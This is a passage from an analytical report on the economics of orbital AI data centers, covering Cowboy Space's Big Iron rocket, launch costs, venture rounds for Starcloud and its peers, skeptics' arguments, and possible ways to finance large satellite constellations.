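Some customers might pay more for orbital computing. BCG lists governments that don't want their data to pass through another country, and satellite operators whose data is already in space. It also includes work that can wait, such as translating documents in bulk. BCG expects orbital data centers to win 10% to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040 from these three uses. The case for work that can wait is the weakest, because a customer who can tolerate a delay can also choose the cheapest site on Earth.

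### Owning the rocket

A company that owns its rocket launches at cost, while its competitors pay the launch company's price. SpaceX already launches its own Starlink satellites at below market rates, according to Starburst's *Launch after launch*. If Starship cost SpaceX $93 a kilogram and SpaceX charged others $500, its own data centers could match the cost of those on the ground, but Starcloud's, at the higher price, could not. BCG expects companies that both mass-produce and own several stages of the business to gain the most.

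Bhatt wants that advantage for Cowboy Space, but the company has to lower the cost of a whole flight. To match a ground site on grid power, it would have to build and launch each satellite for about $8.7 million, excluding the chips. Elon Musk said in 2020 that a new Falcon 9 upper stage alone cost about $10 million. Big Iron's upper stage also needs solar wings, radiators and laser links, and the $8.7 million has to cover fuel, launch crews and wear on the first stage. The limit rises to about $12 million against a battery-powered site, and to $17 million if customers pay the rent assumed above and keep the chips busy 70% of the time.

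The cost per flight also depends on how often the rocket flies. Suppose Cowboy Space spent $1.5 billion on developing the rocket and building factories and launch pads, and spread that cost over ten years of flights. This would add $1.5 million to each flight at 100 flights a year, but $15 million at ten a year, which is more than the total a flight could cost if orbital computing is to match the cost of computing on the ground.

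Yaffe's argument about not paying to launch the same metal twice also weakens as launches get cheaper. If the design avoids launching five tons of extra metal, it saves $7.5 million at $1,500 a kilogram but only $500,000 at $100. The design is therefore most valuable while launches are expensive, which is also when orbital data centers are least able to compete with those on the ground.

Starship could also beat Big Iron on cost. Forethought estimates that a Starship launch would cost SpaceX about $14 million if each stage flew ten times. Each launch could carry six 25-ton satellites, for about $2.3 million per satellite. Big Iron would need a whole flight and a new upper stage for each satellite, though the stage would replace satellite parts that SpaceX would have to build separately.

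Cowboy Space would benefit most if Starship were late or SpaceX charged outsiders a high price. At $500 a kilogram, launching a 25-ton satellite on Starship would cost $12.5 million, a price Big Iron could more realistically beat. But if Starship works as Forethought hopes, Cowboy Space would have to compete with data centers that SpaceX launches at cost.

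## Venture money in orbital AI infrastructure

Cowboy Space's $275 million Series B appears to be the largest venture round so far for a company planning AI data centers in orbit. Starcloud has raised more in total, about $450 million compared with Cowboy Space's $365 million. The table lists the main rounds of 2025 and 2026 for startups that want to run AI in orbit, build satellites that can, or beam power from space. A blank means the company doesn't appear to have published a valuation.

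| Date | Company | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor | Hardware at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Aetherflux | $50 million | | Index and Interlagos | Laboratory tests |
| March 2026 | Starcloud | $170 million | $1.1 billion | Benchmark and EQT | One satellite with an Nvidia GPU |
| May 2026 | Cowboy Space | $275 million | $2 billion | Index | Nothing in orbit |
| May 2026 | Star Catcher | $65 million | | B Capital | Ground tests |
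| June 2026 | Orbital | $5 million | | Andreessen Horowitz's Speedrun program | Nothing in orbit |
| August 2026 | Muon Space | $250 million | $1.5 billion | Eclipse | 11 satellites launched |
| August 2026 | Starcloud | $250 million | $2.3 billion | Manhattan West | Still one satellite |
| November 2026 | Ramon.Space | $124 million | | PSG | Computers on a few hundred satellites |

The 2026 rounds add up to about $1.1 billion. Starcloud, Cowboy Space and Orbital, whose main product would be an orbital data center, raised $700 million of that.

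The other three companies have narrower plans. Muon Space builds constellations for customers, and Riley's *Muon Space raises $250M at $1.5B valuation to scale up satellite output* (2026) lists AI computing in orbit as only one of several uses for the new money. Ramon.Space makes radiation-hardened computers that let satellites process their own data. Nexithon Technologies' *Ramon.Space's $124M Series B Is a Bet on Satellite Compute* (2026) argues that the company's funding round is poor evidence for moving data centers off the ground. Star Catcher wants to beam light to the ordinary solar panels of other satellites, which avoids the clouds that can block Aetherflux's laser. It has raised $88 million in total (Star Catcher, 2026).

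Orbital is apparently the startup that Data Center Frontier calls Orbital Compute. It plans a first test in 2027 and more than 100,000 satellites in total, according to SpaceNews' *Orbital raises $5 million to join orbital data center race*. The $5 million it has raised is less than $50 per satellite.

### How Starcloud's price doubled

Benchmark led the first part of Starcloud's March round and co-led the second with EQT, according to Payload's *Starcloud Raises $170M Series A at $1.1B Valuation*. About a month later, the company was looking for at least $200 million more at a valuation of about $2.2 billion, a source told SpaceNews. On August 21, Starcloud (2026) announced $250 million in funding at a post-money valuation of $2.3 billion.

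Starcloud called this round an extension of its Series A. An extension usually sells more shares at about the same price, but this one valued the company at $2.05 billion before the new money, 86% more than in March. Starcloud had launched no satellites in between. Its only satellite, Starcloud-1, launched in November 2025 with an Nvidia H100, the first data center GPU in orbit. The company has booked two more satellites for 2027.

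Investors value Starcloud and Cowboy Space more highly than Muon, which has launched 11 satellites without a mission failure and has more than 50 in development for customers. The valuations are higher because a company that ran a large share of the world's AI could be worth far more than a satellite builder.

Investors were also paying high prices for space companies that had little to do with AI data centers. According to SatNews headlines, by November Northwood Space had raised $375 million at a $2 billion valuation for a network of ground stations, and Xona had raised $250 million at a $2.45 billion valuation for navigation satellites. *Our Series D Fundraise* (2026), from True Anomaly, announced $650 million for the military space company, which was founded in 2022. Some of Cowboy Space's funding may therefore reflect enthusiasm for space in general.

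These rounds also reflect fewer independent judgments than their number suggests, because some firms invested more than once. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in both Cowboy Space and Orbital. Eclipse led Muon's round and co-led True Anomaly's. Manhattan West, which led the round that valued Starcloud at $2 billion, had already invested in the company in March. An existing shareholder also led the round that valued Cowboy Space at $2 billion. Existing shareholders have less reason to bargain hard, although Manhattan West was only one of many investors in Starcloud's March round.

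### Money that isn't venture capital

SpaceX, Google, Blue Origin and the US government are also putting money into this field, but for different reasons than a venture fund. A fund has to sell its shares within about ten years. Google can pay for its planned 2027 test of AI chips out of its profits, and Jeff Bezos has largely paid for Blue Origin himself, so neither has to persuade outsiders that the work will make money on that schedule. Google also invested in Muon's funding round, which is the only part of its spending here that counts as venture money.

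SpaceX's spending would dwarf the other figures in the table. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor who analyzed its listing document, counted $20.7 billion of capital spending in a year, including $12.7 billion on AI. At that rate, SpaceX spends $700 million on AI about every 20 days, as much as the three orbital data center startups raised in 2026. Most of the AI spending went to data centers on the ground. Buyers of SpaceX shares also get a launch business and Starlink, so nobody can say how much of their money is a bet on orbital computing.

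Government money has mostly supported rockets. In October the Pentagon backed a $150 million loan for a second Florida launch pad for the rocket startup Stoke Space, according to a headline beside SatNews' *Cowboy Space Built a Rocket Because It Couldn’t Find One* (2026). The Pentagon also lent Rocket Lab $150 million to increase production of its Neutron rocket. It wants more companies that can launch its satellites, so these loans are evidence of demand for rockets but provide little evidence about demand for AI in orbit.

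### What drew investors in

SpaceX did the most to make orbital data centers seem credible. Fortune (2026) reported that the company plans up to a million of them and told investors it could start deploying them as early as 2028. SpaceX also says it has launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit each year since 2023. Investors who know little about rockets might reasonably take the idea more seriously when the most experienced launch company plans to try it.

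SpaceX's stock market listing also revived interest in space companies, including those planning orbital data centers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at US$2.3 billion in latest funding* (2026). A listing gives investors a public price to compare startups with, and SpaceX investors such as Manhattan West may have gains to reinvest.

Anthropic is a possible customer for orbital data centers. On May 6 it agreed to buy all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center on the ground with more than 300 megawatts. It also "expressed interest" in working with SpaceX on multiple gigawatts of orbital capacity, according to SpaceNews' *Anthropic to consider using SpaceX orbital data center satellites*. Two gigawatts would take 2,000 of Cowboy Space's satellites. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity on the ground, according to Futurum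 Group's *SpaceX S-1*, but the companies announced no price, amount or date for orbital capacity. A firm order would have gone to SpaceX rather than Cowboy Space.

These events also came too late to fully explain the companies' valuations. The Wall Street Journal reported Cowboy Space's $2 billion valuation in March, before Anthropic's statement and before SpaceX published its listing document on May 20. Starcloud was discussing a $2.2 billion valuation around the end of April. Investors had probably already responded to Elon Musk's and Bezos's predictions, and to reports that SpaceX would go public. The news in May may have helped Starcloud close its August round, but it barely changed the price.

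Nvidia put $25 million into Starcloud's August round, according to an unnamed source cited in The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book* (2026). Venture firms supplied most of the money, but Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, said Nvidia did more technical checking than any of them and invested because of the data from Starcloud-1.

Nvidia had other reasons to invest. It sells the chips that Starcloud would buy, and $25 million was about an hour's revenue for Nvidia in its 2026 financial year. Its space product, the Space-1 Vera Rubin module, did not yet exist in August, and Starcloud hoped to fly one in late 2028. Cowboy Space had said in May that it would put these modules on a satellite in early 2027, so that satellite may have to carry something else.

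With launches in short supply, Starcloud plans to spend part of its new funding on reserving future ones. Johnston admitted that the company would have difficulties if SpaceX had no room for it in 2029, according to The Next Web. Another startup, Portal Space Systems, bought a whole Falcon 9 for a 2028 mission, according to Payload's *Starcloud Announces $250M Series A Extension*. Some of the venture money going into orbital AI will therefore go to launch companies, including SpaceX.

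Cowboy Space sees the launch shortage as a reason to build its own rocket. Nick Warfield, writing in SatNews in May, called this the strong part of its case, since nobody else's rockets could carry 20,000 satellites of 20 tons each. That's true of today's rockets. But the shortage shows only that many companies want to reach orbit, mostly for communications and military work, and not that anyone wants to rent GPUs there.

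Investors may also have noticed how unpopular data centers on the ground have become. About 71% of Americans told Gallup in spring 2026 that they opposed having one built near them, according to Payload. Johnston said on *Greetings, Earthlings*, a podcast from the venture firm Sequoia Capital, that he expects space to become the main place for new AI computing within a decade, because falling launch costs will make it cheaper there than on the ground.

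### What the skeptics say

Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment firm SoftBank, dismissed space data centers in June as a bet on the AI race rather than a business, according to The Next Web. Son is not averse to risk, having spent much of his career backing expensive and unlikely technology. But SoftBank is also investing enormous sums in data centers on the ground, which would lose value if orbital computing became cheap.

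SpaceX warned investors that its work on orbital AI involved unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). US law requires companies to disclose such risks, and disclosure protects them from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that SpaceX expects to fail. It does show that SpaceX would not promise shareholders that the idea would work.

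SpaceWar draws a stronger conclusion from the document, arguing that SpaceX is a satellite internet business with an AI division that burns cash, and that only orbital data centers could justify its valuation. SpaceX had $18.67 billion of revenue in 2025, a third more than the year before, and a net loss of $4.94 billion. If its shareholders come to agree with SpaceWar and the share price falls, the startups could find it much harder to raise their next round, because investors have been using SpaceX as a reason to back them.

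Nexithon Technologies objects to the cost of orbital data centers, citing skeptics who think they cost 8 to 10 times as much as those on the ground, compared with BCG's estimate of 2.5 to 3 times. It sees a real but small market in processing satellite data in orbit, where Ramon.Space already has customers. Ramon.Space's chips are much slower than a modern GPU, but satellite operators save money by sending down less data, regardless of what computing costs on the ground.

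The skeptics can also point to the lack of sales. Starcloud had disclosed no revenue as of May, according to Sacra's *Starcloud* (2026). Crusoe, a cloud computing company, plans to offer a limited number of GPUs on one of Starcloud's satellites in 2027. Starcloud says the satellites it has booked will also serve US government agencies. These plans are stronger evidence of demand than an expression of interest, but the two satellites will have 16 kilowatts between them, less than a millionth of the 20 gigawatts that Starcloud wants.

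Starcloud's production target is also too low for the 88,000 satellites in its FCC application. Johnston wants to build 100 satellites a week, or about 5,200 a year. If each lasts five years, the constellation would level off at about 26,000.

Venture investors can accept a high chance of failure, so the skeptics' better argument is about who would profit if orbital computing succeeds. SpaceX could keep most of the profit if Starship makes orbital computing cheap, and it may stay too expensive for everyone if Starship doesn't. A startup needs launches to become cheap without SpaceX taking the whole market, and Cowboy Space is trying to achieve that by building its own rocket.

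### What Big Iron says about funding

Press accounts of Cowboy Space's Big Iron announcement in October mention no new financing. The announcement shows how the company is spending the money it raised in May. It has tested a combustion chamber, leased a large factory near Seattle and started preparing its next satellite. The most recent large round for an orbital data center startup appears to be Starcloud's in August.

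The $275 million Cowboy Space raised in May 2026 is unlikely to last until its first flight. If the company still had all of it that month and had to make it last until December 2028, it could spend about $9 million a month. That would cover about 350 aerospace engineers if each cost $25,000 a month, including benefits and equipment, with nothing left for factories, engines or test flights. The company had about 45 employees in June and could stay small for a while, but it would need more people to build 86-meter rockets.

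The next round will therefore probably have to pay for turbopumps, a complete engine, test stands, a launch pad and the first rockets. The first data center adds about $26 million for chips and other computer hardware alone. Unveiling the rocket first makes sense because it helps attract engineers and possible customers as well as investors. The company hasn't said it is raising money.

New investors will want results, and Reason-1 may provide an early one. In late October, Yaffe told Woodburn that the company would probably first try to beam power within a few weeks and that there had been "zero red flags" in tests so far. As of early December, the company doesn't appear to have reported an attempt. A success would show that the team can build and operate a satellite, but it wouldn't be evidence about the rocket, which will take most of the investors' money.

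Other rocket startups have usually needed more money than Cowboy Space has raised, even though their rockets are much smaller. Stoke, for example, raised $260 million in January 2025, which more than doubled its total, according to Pillsbury, the law firm that advised it. Stoke raised another $510 million that October, bringing its total to $990 million, and its rocket still hadn't flown.

| Company and rocket | Payload to low Earth orbit | Raised before first flight | First flight |
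|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Lab, Electron | About 300 kg | $148 million | May 2017, didn't reach orbit |
| ABL, RS1 | About 1,350 kg | About $400 million | January 2023, failed |
| Relativity, Terran 1 | About 1,250 kg | About $1.3 billion | March 2023, didn't reach orbit |
| Stoke, Nova | About 3,000 kg | $990 million by October 2025 | Not by then |
| Cowboy Space, Big Iron | More than 15,000 kg, to a higher orbit | About $365 million by May 2026 | Planned for December 2028 |

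The comparison is rough because Relativity spent much of its money on a larger rocket that it hoped to fly later, and Stoke is trying to reuse its upper stage, which is very difficult. SpaceX spent less developing the first Falcon 9 than Cowboy Space has raised, but it wasn't also developing a data center.

Cowboy Space would have to raise another $625 million to match Stoke's $990 million. If new investors valued it at $2 billion before their investment, the same as in May, they would get about 24% of the company, and the Series B investors' stake would shrink from 13.75% to about 10.5%. SatNews describes May's $2 billion as post-money, which supports the 13.75% figure. A higher valuation would dilute the existing investors less, so they have a strong interest in good news before the next round.

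### The gap between $365 million and 20,000 satellites

Cowboy Space has raised $365 million, or about $18,000 for each of the 20,000 satellites in its full constellation. The previous section's estimate for a one-megawatt satellite was $36 million, including chips and an allowance for failures, with launch at $100 a kilogram. At that price, $365 million would pay for about ten satellites, even if the rocket cost nothing to develop. The full constellation would cost about $720 billion, nearly 2,000 times what the company has raised. Replacing it every five years would cost about $144 billion a year.

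Cowboy Space could instead build the smaller business described earlier, with 100 launches a year and 500 satellites, for about $18 billion. That is still about 50 times what the company has raised, and more than any space startup could expect from venture firms.

Demonstrations are far cheaper than constellations. Starcloud designed, built and launched its first satellite in 21 months on $3 million of early funding, according to Ex Terra's *Space Infrastructure Startup Raises $170 Million in Series A Round*. Venture capital suits this kind of work because a few million dollars can show whether an idea deserves much more. Venture capital could also pay for a first rocket, but the constellation would need other funding.

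### Who could pay for the rest

Customers could pay in advance or sign contracts to buy computing for years. Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month comes to $15 billion a year, so one customer of that size could support the smaller constellation. But a customer will want to see a working satellite before signing, and Cowboy Space can't launch one of its own design until it builds the rocket. Big AI companies also have little reason to commit to a startup while SpaceX is offering a similar service and can supply capacity on the ground in the meantime.

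Lenders could finance the satellites once there were contracts to lend against. At an interest rate of 10%, repaying $36 million over five years costs about $9.5 million a year. A satellite with 800 GPUs that rent for $2 an hour and are busy 70% of the time earns about $9.8 million a year, which leaves almost nothing for staff or ground stations. At 15%, the repayments rise to $10.7 million and the satellite loses money.

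A lender might well want 15%. If a data center on the ground fails, the lender can seize the chips and sell them, but it can't repossess a satellite. The lender would have to rely on the customer's contract and on insurance, and insurers would charge a lot to cover a new rocket. Cheap loans would therefore become available only after Big Iron had flown successfully several times, probably in the 2030s.

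Public shareholders have more money than venture firms and can be more patient than lenders. Robinhood raised about $1.9 billion when it went public, enough for about 53 satellites. But companies usually wait to list until they have some revenue. Muon's chief executive, Jonny Dyer, has said that a listing in 2027 is unlikely without a clearer view of future revenue, even though his company has a sales pipeline of more than $10 billion. Cowboy Space would have a harder time explaining its prospects, unless investors were excited enough about orbital AI to buy shares without a clear view of its revenue.

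Governments could help at the beginning. With a guarantee like Stoke's, Cowboy Space could borrow $150 million at a lower interest rate, because the government would promise to repay the loan if the company couldn't. That would cover a good part of a launch site but only four satellites. The military might also pay a high price for computing that doesn't depend on a foreign power grid or a vulnerable building. DatacenterDynamics' *Orbital data centers? Or just distributed LEO compute?* (2026) suggests that strategic priorities like this may be securing demand despite the marketing around the field. An order for 20 satellites would be worth about $720 million at cost, which would transform Cowboy Space but supply only a thousandth of its planned constellation.

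### How to tell lasting demand from a fashion

The best evidence of lasting demand would be a customer that pays for orbital computing, could have used a data center on the ground, and renews the contract. Crusoe's GPUs on Starcloud's satellite could be an early test in 2027. If Crusoe's customers pay a normal price and keep the chips busy, the demand is real, though tiny. Work for satellite operators wouldn't settle the question, because they already buy onboard computers from companies like Ramon.Space. Orders for rides on Big Iron wouldn't settle it either, because they could reflect the shortage of rockets.

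If investors were following a fashion, valuations would rise and fall with SpaceX's share price while the startups' own results stayed the same. Starcloud's valuation nearly doubled without a new launch, which fits that pattern, though Nvidia had flight data to study. It would be more reassuring if a new investor with its own rocket engineers led Cowboy Space's next round after a successful test of a complete engine.

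Investors may learn the most from bad news. Starship or Big Iron will probably have expensive setbacks before 2030. If customers keep their contracts and lenders keep lending after one, they must believe in the business. Companies that follow a fashion tend to find another use for their technology when investors lose interest. Cowboy Space has already changed its main product once, from electricity to computing, and Big Iron Express would give it a third business if that happened to orbital AI.
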